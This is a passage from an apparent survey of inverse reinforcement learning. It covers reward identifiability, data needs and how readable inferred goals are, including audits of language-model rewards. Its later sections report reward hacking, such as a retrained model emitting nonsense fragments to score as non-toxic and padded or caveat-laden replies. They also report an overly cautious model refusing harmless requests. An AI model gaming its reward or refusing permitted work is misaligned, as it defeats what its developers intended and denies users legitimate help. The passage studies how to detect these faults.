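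Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, actions must have predictable effects, and a chain of linked states must connect every state to every other. Two states are linked if a person could reach either of them in one step from the same state.

The corridor does not meet the last condition if the walker has to move at every step. The walker then alternates between odd and even squares, so with γ = 1, adding 1 to the reward of every even square and subtracting 1 from that of every odd square doesn't change their behaviour. If the walker can also stand still, these reward changes do affect behaviour, which removes this ambiguity.

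In one test, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to move differently. The table gives average scores over five runs with the disabled ant.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| Training on the adversarial IRL reward, state only | 130.3 |
| Copying the policy that GAIL learned on the healthy ant | −58.8 |

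The ant trained on the inferred reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. It still scored well under half of what an ant trained on the true reward did. The result may also be hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020), which introduced a later IRL method, reports that a rerun of adversarial IRL on the same task did not match the original performance.

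A simpler test, in which a point had to reach a target in a maze, shows why the restriction matters. When the researchers moved the opening in the wall to the other side, only the version whose reward depended on the state alone reached the target consistently. Rewards that could also depend on the action encouraged the old, now-blocked path, as with the robot that pushed against the barrier.

The restriction is a drawback when people care about how they do something. Someone who prefers the stairs to the lift ends up on the same floor either way, so a reward that depends only on the floor can't represent that preference. This drawback may be reflected in Fu and colleagues' tests without any change of environment. On a simulated running animal called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

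### Watching the same person somewhere else

If roadworks make the flat route 30 minutes longer than the hill route, and the traveller now takes the flat route 29% of the time, the observer gets a second equation, in which the weight on the hill minus 30 times the weight per minute is −0.90. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 20 × (weight per minute) = 2.00. The weight per minute is therefore 0.1 and the weight on the hill is 2.10, so the traveller is in a hurry.

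Cao and colleagues proved more generally that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if an observer knows how a person acts in two environments that have the same reward but differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Each environment has its own unknown value function, and the two policies provide equations that connect them. With n states, there are 2n unknown values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the equations leave only one degree of freedom, which is that constant.

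The second environment needs a clearly different ratio of hills to extra minutes. A trip with two hills on one route and 20 extra minutes on the other would only repeat the first equation. An 11-minute difference would give a new equation, but not a very useful one, because the hurried traveller would take the flat route on 73.1% of trips and the unhurried one on 74.8%. A small error in the measured shares would cause a large error in the weights. Cao and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, which assumes that the observer knows the policies exactly.

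A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. At the last step, a person has no future steps to plan for, so an observer who knows what the final state is worth can infer from the person's choice how the immediate rewards of the actions compare. Earlier choices also depend on future rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that the way behaviour changes as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states.

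All these results assume that the person wants the same thing in both situations. A traveller who is late for work during the roadworks may give minutes more weight than usual, and the two equations would then describe different sets of weights.

If an observer can choose the environments, which should they pick? Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this. The active learning in the Lunar Lander test chose where a demonstration should start, but the environment's dynamics stayed the same, so it couldn't remove shaping. Villin and colleagues change the dynamics:

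1. Ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until there is a rough estimate of the reward.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the best behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward.
3. Choose the environment that responds most to the changes that earlier demonstrations have said least about.
4. Collect a demonstration, update the reward and go back to step 2.

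In the route example, step 3 would avoid another 10-minute difference, because that would only add information about a combination of weights the observer already knows.

The tests used sets of 100 small mazes with randomly placed walls and three goals of different value. Without the first step, the active method needed 20 demonstrations to learn a reward as useful as one learned from 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the mazes. The full method caught up after about 60, so the first step was longer than necessary. The active method often chose unsolvable mazes, in which walls cut off all the goals. The simulated demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the ordinary squares had the same reward.

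The benefit depends on the choice of environments. In another test, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. When the training environments were unevenly varied, the loss was 0.126 with active choice and 0.196 with an even rotation. When they were about equally different from one another, the losses were 0.029 and 0.032. If a new environment depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the training environments reveals, further demonstrations in them can't remove the resulting error. The tests used small environments and simulated demonstrators who behaved exactly as the model assumed, and in many real settings nobody can change the environment.

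### Choosing one reward from those that fit

Sometimes there is only one environment and no safe assumption about the reward, but a system still has to act. It then needs a rule for choosing among the rewards in the feasible set.

When several rewards could explain the same behaviour, many methods prefer a simple one. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the example that someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. For rewards that change over time, they propose choosing either the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features.

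Simplicity can give strange answers, though. A Laplacian prior favours small weights, so it selects the point on the traveller's line with the smallest total absolute weight. That point has a weight of 0 on the hill and −0.11 per minute, which means that the traveller doesn't mind hills and enjoys long journeys. If the observer measures time in hours instead, the same prior selects a weight of 1.10 on the hill and 0 on time, even though the traveller's behaviour is the same.

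Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing approaches into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits the behaviour and treat it as correct, which often fails in new environments. Worst-case methods choose the policy with the smallest loss under the least favourable reward, and can be too cautious. Average-case methods, including Bayesian IRL, minimise the expected loss over all rewards that fit the behaviour (the feasible set).

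Averaging over rewards requires a prior, and Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual one isn't neutral. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1. But some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others, so the prior gives them a higher probability before any behaviour is observed. Lazzati and Metelli instead use a prior under which every policy that always takes the same action in a given state is equally likely. They then derive a formula for the centroid, or average, of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and use it for planning.

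In a simplified version of the route example, the weight per minute is equally likely to be anything from 0.01 to 0.1. Choosing the centre of the line gives weights of 0.055 per minute and 1.65 on the hill. For a flat route that takes 30 minutes longer, these weights predict an even split. This is a reasonable compromise between 29% and 71%, but it is wrong for both the hurried traveller and the unhurried one.

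Lazzati and Metelli's *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a way to calculate how much performance an application could lose because of the ambiguity. The method then chooses the answer that does best under the worst reward in the feasible set. A large potential loss is a good reason to look for different data before acting.

### Ties between listed goals

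Limiting the possible goals to a list of destinations avoids the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, because each goal comes with a fixed form of reward, such as −1 for every step until arrival. The list is therefore an assumption about the reward, much like an anchor or a state-only restriction. Two goals on the list can still explain the observed behaviour equally well.

Suppose the candidates are the kitchen, the meeting room beyond it and the exit, all with equal priors. After two steps to the left, the kitchen and the meeting room each have a probability of just under 0.50, and the exit has 0.01. That tie lasts until the walker reaches the kitchen. If the observer omits the meeting room, the kitchen's probability is 0.98, as before, with no sign of the tie.

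Some goals can't be told apart even after the person arrives. Someone may go to the kitchen every morning for coffee, or to see a colleague who is always there at that time. Both goals predict the same walk, so their likelihoods are equal. If the prior probability of coffee is 0.7, the posterior stays at 0.7, whether the observer has watched for one morning or a thousand. An observer who has listed both goals can see that the question is open, but one who has listed only "kitchen" will be almost certain of an answer that covers both. To learn more, the observer needs to see what the person does on a morning when the coffee machine is broken or the colleague is away.

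## How much data does each approach need?

Published figures range from a single demonstration to hundreds of thousands of samples, partly because they count different things. Besides demonstrations, a method may use information about the environment, such as a map of the corridor, and knowledge built into the hypothesis space, such as that the café and the library are the only possible goals. A method that starts with more of this knowledge can work with fewer demonstrations.

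### Counting steps in the corridor

For the café and the library, the Bayesian figure takes one line of arithmetic. Each step towards the café multiplies its odds by exp(2β), which adds 2β to the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds). A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6. With an even prior, the observer therefore needs n steps, where

n ≥ 4.6 / (2β)

At β = 1 this gives 2.3, so three steps are enough. At β = 0.5 it gives 4.6, so the observer needs five steps and a longer corridor. A prior that favors the library nine to one adds ln 9, or 2.2, to the evidence needed, which raises the number of steps at β = 1 from three to four.

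These are net steps, because a step back cancels a step forward. At β = 1, the walker goes the wrong way 12% of the time and takes about 4 steps on average to get three steps ahead. At β = 0.5, it goes the wrong way 27% of the time and takes about 11 steps to get five steps ahead. At β = 0.1, the observer needs a lead of 23 steps, which takes about 230 steps to reach. When behaviour is already close to random, halving β roughly quadruples the data needed.

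Adding more goals costs surprisingly little. Suppose N corridors lead out of a hall, with one possible goal at the far end of each. Every step down the right corridor adds 2β to the log-odds of the true goal against each of its rivals, so the requirement becomes

n ≥ (4.6 + ln(N − 1)) / (2β)

| Possible goals | Net steps at β = 1 | Net steps at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 11 | 4 | 7 |
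| 101 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,001 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,000,001 | 10 | 19 |

In Bayesian goal inference, the number of observed steps needed to identify a goal grows with the logarithm of the number of possible goals, but only if the steps distinguish the true goal from all the others. For example, if a meeting room lies beyond a kitchen, someone's steps toward the kitchen don't show which of the two rooms they are heading for.

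### What the theory of IRL counts

Theoretical work on IRL usually studies a harder problem than picking a destination. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) asked how much data it takes to estimate the whole feasible set of rewards. Their observer can query a simulator about any action in any state, and each query returns one randomly drawn next state. They proved a lower limit on the number of queries any method needs in the worst case, and showed that querying every state and action equally often comes close to that limit.

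One example is a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, the same rules at every step and episodes of 20 steps. Learning the rewards to within 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1 and with 99% confidence, can require at least 700,000 queries. The main proof assumes that the observer already knows the demonstrator's policy, so all of these queries are used to learn how the environment works and none is a demonstration. The observer needs to know how the environment works because the feasible set includes every shaped version of a reward, and shaping depends on where each action leads.

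Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error in an inferred reward into two parts, one from misjudging the demonstrator's policy and one from misjudging the environment. In their example, a person would rather have a treasure than a carrot, but doesn't recommend the path to the treasure because the treasure is hard to reach. An observer unaware of the difficulty could easily conclude that the person prefers the carrot.

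The AceIRL algorithm has no simulator, so it has to travel to a state to learn about it. In a test with four paths, it needed 10,780 samples to find a reasonably good policy, while random exploration needed 17,840. Querying a simulator evenly took only 1,900 samples, because it could query the far end of a path without traveling there. In a small grid world, all the methods needed between 35 and 48 samples.

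Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, count whole episodes, which is closer to what people usually mean by demonstrations. Their result for recorded expert episodes includes a factor log N, where N measures the size of the hypothesis space, roughly the number of value functions the observer has to tell apart. For a finite list, log N is at most the logarithm of the list's length, as in the hall. If the reward could be anything, log N can grow in proportion to the number of states. Apart from this factor, the amount of data needed is similar to that for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data.

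In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of a larger error. The table omits constants and some logarithms.

| Work | One unit of data | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues | A simulator query, with the demonstrator's policy known | H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε² |
| Lindner and colleagues | An observed transition and the demonstrator's choice | H⁵SA / ε² |
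| Zhao and colleagues | A complete expert episode | H³S log N / ε² |

The three results measure error in different ways, so the powers of H don't show which method is more efficient. In all of them, halving the error takes about four times as much data.

All three also assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. Any action an optimal demonstrator takes must be among the best, so the observer only has to find out which actions the demonstrator ever takes. The traveller who takes the hilly route on 25% of trips is harder to learn from, because the observer has to estimate that percentage to infer the weight on hills.

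More demonstrations help only if they show something new. *Reward Compatibility (2025)* describes work by Lazzati and colleagues on fixed sets of recorded demonstrations, which may leave out some states entirely. Such data can't determine the feasible set, so the researchers estimate the tightest sets inside and around it.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, reach a similar conclusion for several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. Adding a demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of possible rewards if they spend enough time on state-action pairs the others didn't cover and their limit is small enough. For example, if the earlier demonstrators covered 50 state-action pairs and the new one spends a fifth of the time on others, a limit below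 0.2 / 50 = 0.004 is enough, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the method can recover the right rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal.

### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

Rational Inverse Reasoning, Zandonati and colleagues' method, uses one to three demonstrations to infer a program that describes what a person intended. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, proposes candidate programs. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the program described the person's goal, and the model uses the scores to improve its proposals.

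One demonstration can be strong evidence for a goal if it would be unlikely under the other possible goals. Suppose someone moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If only 5% of the efficient ways to move the mug keep it upright, this demonstration multiplies the odds that the goal includes keeping the mug upright, rather than only getting it to the coaster, by 20. That adds 3.0 to the log-odds, as much as one and a half steps in the corridor at β = 1.

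Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 tasks in which an agent rearranges shapes on a flat surface. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the inferred program worked in a new scene. The comparison method uses the same kind of model to write programs but doesn't use the planner's scores.

| Tasks and demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30% | 19% |
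| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks with conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24% | 14% |

Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate when the method used the scores, but made little difference when it didn't. In tests with a real robot arm, the full method identified the intent in three of four tasks after one demonstration. After three demonstrations, it still identified the intent in three tasks, but its success rate in new scenes rose from 42% to 57%. Without the scores, the success rate after three demonstrations was 10%.

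The method combines these few demonstrations with a lot of existing knowledge. The planner has a model of picking, moving and placing objects, and the vision-language model has learned from data outside the experiment what people commonly want. Removing the scores also removes the planner's knowledge from the inference, so the experiment can't isolate how much Bayes' rule contributed.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of demonstrations needed without computing a posterior over rewards. It combines maximum-entropy IRL with spoken-style instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to mark which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward network if its output changes.

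The task was to hand over a coffee mug near a person, a table and a laptop. For each of five features, a simulated user could want more, want less or not care, which allows 242 preferences. The method worked well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. An earlier method that gave the network the instruction but no mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform similarly. However, one network learned from 40 training preferences together, so five demonstrations per preference meant 200 in total.

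A smaller hypothesis space requires less data. If an instruction shows that only the distance to the laptop matters, just 2 of the 242 preferences remain. In the hall with β = 1, this would reduce the number of steps needed from six to three.

However, the language model has to interpret the instruction correctly. Given clear instructions, it found all the relevant numbers, but about a fifth of those it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues therefore had a language model infer what the person meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, and it clarified the instruction correctly 76% of the time. Shipps (2026), in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, quotes Hwang recommending the method for someone who "doesn't want to spell out all the details of a task".

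The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot. Compared with the earlier method, Masked IRL reduced the loss from choosing a worse trajectory by 45% with the language model's masks and by 59% with perfect masks.

### Predicting where unfamiliar people are going

A hand-built model can replace a large amount of training data. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian had stable preferences and might wrongly believe that some places were closed. The task was to predict the destination from the first part of a path.

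The researchers trained neural networks on 2,040 episodes from 15 pedestrians, labeled by destination. Their main network also learned from labels for preferences and beliefs, which real recordings don't contain. They compared these networks with a Bayesian inverse planner that had a map and assumed people take nearly the shortest path. The planner needed no training apart from choosing β. Its prior came from how often the same pedestrian had gone to each place on ten earlier trips.

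The table shows how often each method picked the right destination for 15 new pedestrians whose patterns of false belief did not appear in the training data.

| Share of path seen | Bayesian planner | Main network | Network given only the current path | Earlier trips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.8% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 39.8% | 38.0% | 27.5% | 14.2% |
| 75% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 41.0% | 14.2% |
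| 100% | 94.2% | 55.9% | 43.8% | 14.2% |

The planner was well ahead early on, but the main network had almost caught up by the halfway point. For familiar pedestrians with familiar patterns of belief, the network was slightly better at that point (36.3% versus 34.8%). The large gap at the end is partly due to the network's design, which averages information over the whole path and so reduces the influence of the final position.

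The last column shows how accurate the planner's prior could be without the current path. Most of the planner's accuracy came from combining that prior with the map and the movement model. The planner's main assumption was correct because the simulator generated nearly shortest paths. Doering and colleagues therefore treat the planner's accuracy as an approximate upper limit for any method in this setting.

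### Do Bayesian methods need less data?

The amount of data needed depends on what the observer is trying to find out, as the traveller's choice of route shows. Suppose one observer considers only two possible weights on hills, 0 and 1.10, with equal priors. If the true weight is 1.10, each trip adds 0.13 to that weight's log-odds on average, so the observer needs about 35 trips to reach 99% confidence. A second observer, who allows the weight to be any number, needs about 2,050 trips to narrow the 95% range to 0.1 on either side of the estimate. Both use Bayes' rule and the same model of choice, but the second needs nearly 60 times as much data because estimating the weight this precisely is harder than choosing between two values.

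A method that kept the list of possible destinations but didn't use Bayes' rule wouldn't necessarily need more data. With an even prior, a point estimate would give the same destination as Bayesian inference after every step in the corridor, but it wouldn't show whether that destination's probability was 88% or 99%.

A fair test would compare a full posterior with a point estimate, keeping the hypothesis space, prior and choice model the same. Choi and Kim's grid experiments came close to this, and the point estimate usually did better. Many Bayesian systems do need less data, as is commonly claimed, but much of the saving comes from their lists, maps and planners. Building these takes work, which is easier to justify for a household robot with three demonstrations than for a service like Google Maps with a vast supply of recorded trips.

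Bayes' rule can still reduce the amount of data needed by showing when the evidence is sufficient and, in active learning, which demonstration to request next. But this can depend on knowledge supplied in advance. Lindner and colleagues point out that an early Bayesian method for active IRL (Lopes et al., 2009) needed both a prior over rewards and complete knowledge of how the environment worked.

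## Can people read and check the inferred goal?

An inferred goal is safer to act on if a person can find the mistakes in it first. A fair test is whether the person can state the goal in their own words, use it to predict what the agent will do, and find where it is wrong. Anyone can read the corridor result, "kitchen 0.98, exit 0.02", say what it means, and predict a left turn. Finding a mistake in it is harder, because the figures would be the same if the walker were looking for the photocopier. But a colleague who knows the building can at least notice that the photocopier is missing from the list.

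The methods described so far return four main kinds of answer:

| Output | Stating the goal | Predicting behaviour from it | Finding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of named goals | Easy | Easy if the person knows the layout | Look for goals missing from the list |
| Program | Possible if the code is short | Run the program | Read the code, or run it in a new setting |
| Weight for each named feature | Partly possible | Needs a planner, except in small problems | Look for a weight with the wrong sign or size |
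| Neural reward network | Not possible directly | Needs planning or training | Score examples, or train a system on the reward |

A reader can do the planning by hand when there are only two weights, as with the hurried traveller's 21 extra minutes to avoid the hill. Nobody could do that with the 22 weights that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers' routes. A neural reward network is even harder to work through because none of its internal parts are named.

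### Readable weights can mislead

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) deliberately kept the reward in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* small enough to inspect. Their method, PARED, infers a reward for a language model's replies from examples of good ones. It describes each reply by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topic. A simple classifier learns to separate the example replies from the model's own, and the logarithm of its score is the reward. Replies for adults and for children have separate weights, so a developer can compare what counts as a good answer for each audience.

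These weights could still mislead a reader. If every extra 100 words in the example replies comes with one extra point of helpfulness, then a weight of 1 per point of helpfulness and 0 on length fits as well as 0 on helpfulness and 1 per 100 words. The first pair looks reassuring, but the second would train a model to pad its answers. A method that returns a point estimate shows only one of them. A posterior would include both, but each weight on its own would just look uncertain, so a reader would have to look at how the weights vary together.

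PARED also includes the square of each feature and the product of each pair, which makes 44 weights in all. The weight on a product can reverse a feature's effect, so someone who reads only the feature's own weight can get that effect wrong. For example, if length has a weight of 1 and the product of length and helpfulness has a weight of −0.2, extra length raises the reward of a reply with a helpfulness score of 3 and lowers the reward of one with a score of 8.

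The names need checking too. In PARED, another language model assigns the helpfulness score, so the weight applies to helpfulness as that model scores it. Like GAIL's discriminator, the classifier that supplies PARED's reward measures only how the examples differ from the current replies of the model being trained. A weight near zero on length may therefore mean that length doesn't matter, or that the model already writes replies of the right length.

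The classifier scored a randomly chosen example reply higher than a randomly chosen reply from the model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when Wiliński and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 replies from one model, its choice beat a random alternative in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. They suggest that the 16 replies were often too similar for selection to help much. They also accept that a model can still exploit a readable reward, although readability can make the exploited feature easier to find.

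### A readable habit may not be a goal

Programs can be easier to read than weights, but they may describe something other than a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use short Python programs to predict what people will do. They start from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. An observer can predict the crossing without knowing where the person is going. Their method, ROTE, has three steps:

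1. Show a language model what the person saw and did, and ask it for many short programs that would produce the same actions.
2. Weight the programs with Bayes' rule. Each program predicts one action per step, which gets a probability of 1 − ε. The other actions share ε equally.
3. Run the most probable programs in the current situation and average their predictions, using the weights.

If there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, the action a program predicts has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others has 0.02. Each extra mistake therefore divides a program's odds by 45, so a few steps can be enough to choose between programs.

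The main tests used a grid world where agents walk around obstacles and carry coloured blocks. Ten people acted out ten routines, and 25 others watched 20 steps of a routine and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as the human observers did, and more accurately than behavioural cloning or AutoToM. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People were much better on goal-directed routines, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

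The programs ROTE inferred from a scripted agent's actions in one grid also predicted that agent's actions in a different grid. These predictions were less accurate than in the original grid but more accurate than the other methods' predictions. So a person can read these programs and use them to predict behaviour.

They don't necessarily reveal what anyone wants, though. In the office corridor, one program might turn left at the door and walk five steps, while another looks up where the kitchen is and takes the shortest route. Both predict the same five steps, so Bayes' rule can't separate them by likelihood. A preference for short code might well favour the first, for reasons unrelated to the walker. If the kitchen moves, the first program still turns left, as a system trained by imitation would.

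A readable habit therefore counts as a goal only if the code contains something to achieve and a way of finding other routes to it. Some of ROTE's test routines had this structure, including one that searched for all the green blocks. Zandonati and colleagues' programs instead describe the intended result and leave a planner to find the actions. Jha and colleagues claim only to predict actions, not beliefs or goals. Predicting actions is enough for a robot that has to keep out of someone's way, but a robot meant to help when the traffic light breaks also needs to know where the person was going.

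### Auditing a language model

Language models are currently the hardest case for reading and checking an inferred goal. It is hard to tell what training against a reward model has encouraged. An auditor can treat the trained model as the demonstrator and try to infer its reward from its outputs.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried this on models whose training objective they already knew. They trained several small language models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave the original and trained versions the same prompts and collected a continuation of about 20 tokens (word fragments) from each. Every pair counts as a comparison that the trained version won. If o⁺ is its output and o⁻ is the original's, the likelihood is

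P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

Here φ(o) is the list of numbers that the language model uses to represent the text, θ is the list of reward weights, and α is a fixed scale. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, but no person compared the texts, so the labels are noisy. On a set of high-risk prompts, only about 12% to 26% of the original models' outputs were toxic, so many pairs probably contain two harmless texts.

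The audit starts with a Gaussian prior centred on zero and approximates the posterior with another Gaussian. It divides the pairs into five rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The table compares one round with five for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
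| Chance of scoring a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty about single texts that comes from the reward weights | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior's covariance | −196 | −897 |

The log-determinant measures the volume of the posterior, so its fall of 701 in the last row means that far fewer sets of weights remained plausible. This model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, each with its own weight, so the typical weight's variance shrank by only about 29%.

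A smaller posterior isn't always more accurate, either. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the shrinkage must come from additional data or from the approximation, not from using rounds. The approximation also ignores correlations between weights, which matter when several weightings fit equally well. If two weights have a correlation of 0.99 in a Gaussian posterior, this kind of approximation makes each look about seven times as certain as it is, so the traveller's weights on hills and minutes would both appear settled.

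Bou and colleagues also tested whether the posterior could expose shortcuts. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected outputs. In the scores below, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Success at identifying marked outputs |
|---|---|
| Toxicity score of the output | 0.55–0.58 |
| Average inferred reward | 0.63–0.70 |
| Variance of the inferred reward | 0.86–0.88 |

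The variance, which a point estimate can't provide, is clearly the most useful signal, but it mainly detects unusual text. When the reward is a weighted sum and the weights are treated as independent, the variance necessarily grows as a text's features move away from the average. That largely explains its correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. A high variance is a good reason to distrust the inferred reward on a particular text, but it doesn't show that the language model relies on the keyword.

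The most informative check was to retrain the original model using the average inferred reward in place of the classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. This is reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the outputs stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the classifier. Accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the first-round failure, because it was nearly identical after one round and after five.

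The audit therefore lets people check the reward but not read it, because the reward's weights apply to unnamed features of an embedding. The researchers could call the objective "avoid toxicity" because they had chosen it. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have to guess it by studying high-scoring and low-scoring texts. The method also treats a whole 20-token output as a single choice, which avoids the ambiguity about future rewards described earlier but wouldn't be realistic for an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps to complete a task.

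### Learning from the pairs a reward gets wrong

An inferred reward can rank most pairs of texts correctly and still get important ones wrong. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses on the difficult pairs. Its method, failure-aware IRL, counts a pair as a failure if the reward ranks it wrongly or gives both texts nearly the same score. If toxicity labels are available, the method also looks for texts that the reward misclassifies. A separate part of the reward is trained only on the failures and must separate them by a wider margin than usual. Training starts with the obvious errors and moves on to subtler ones.

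The researchers again trained models to avoid toxicity, and collected 20,000 pairs from each. They measured how well the inferred reward classified texts and how far its scores were from those of the true reward, after adjusting for shift and scale. On the distance measure, 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum. These are the results for the maximum-entropy versions:

| Method | Classification score (F1, higher is better) | Distance from the true reward (lower is better) |
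|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version without labels classified texts best but was furthest from the true reward. The paper's discussion says this version had the smallest distance, but the paper's own results contradict that. The two measures can disagree because classification depends only on which side of a threshold each text falls, so a reward can classify texts well and still be badly wrong about how much worse one text is than another.

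Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints reduce the number of rewards that fit, but those constraints may exclude the true reward. If two texts are almost equally good, requiring a wide gap between them rules out the correct answer. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake a real near-tie for an error, which could be why the version without labels ended up further away.

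The practical results were better. A model retrained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. On 10,000 online comments not used in training, the failure-aware reward was right on about 1,001 that standard IRL got wrong, and wrong on about 457 that standard IRL got right. As in the first audit, though, the reward is a function of unnamed text features, so a person still can't read it.

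### Looking for reward hacking inside the reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to make the recovered reward readable after fitting it. For each prompt, they take one reply from a model after training and four from the model before training. A reward network learns to pick out the trained model's reply. In the underlying theory, and leaving out a scale factor, the reward it learns is

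R(prompt, reply) = log(probability of the reply after training / probability before) + a constant for the prompt

For example, if training raises a reply's probability from 1% to 4%, its reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. Like the log π(a|s) reward in the corridor, this formula fits any change in behaviour, including accidental side effects of training. Beigi and colleagues want a reward that explains the change and that they can break into parts, and they don't claim to recover the exact original.

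To take it apart, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward network's internal activity as a small number of active features. Each feature has a fixed weight, so the reward for a reply becomes a sum of separate contributions, which they call a scorecard. They then look for features linked to reward hacking:

1. Collect a small set of replies known to be hacked, meaning that they score well for bad reasons.
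2. Calculate each feature's average contribution to the reward on those replies.
3. Flag the feature if its contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. Show a language model the passages that activate the feature most, and ask it to describe what they have in common.

If a feature normally contributes 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and contributes 0.5 on hacked replies, the method flags it because it is three standard deviations above normal. For a model that habitually wrote too much, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. A developer can read and disagree with these descriptions, unlike embedding weights, although they are another model's summaries of the features.

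The recovered reward had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with five known reward models. For three kinds of hacking, the flagged features identified hacked replies with a score of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing. Using the original reward's scores instead gave 0.68 to 0.72.

Retraining with a penalty on those features gave evidence that they contributed to the problem. In an artificial test with a known "gold" reward, the gap between the training reward and the gold reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41. In an overly cautious model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

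The method's main weakness is that it first needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so somebody must already know what the hacking looks like. It can explain a known fault in detail but may miss one that nobody has thought of.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, search without such examples, but their method, Obj-Disco, has more information because it uses the training reward itself and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. It finds the replies whose rewards its current list of objectives explains worst, and asks a language model to describe how replies to those prompts changed during training. It then adds to the list the description that most improves the fit, and repeats the process.

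In one trial, a reward model intended to promote helpfulness produced these objectives and weights:

- **0.35:** more specific and clearer practical advice
- **0.27:** longer replies
- **0.08:** more permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts

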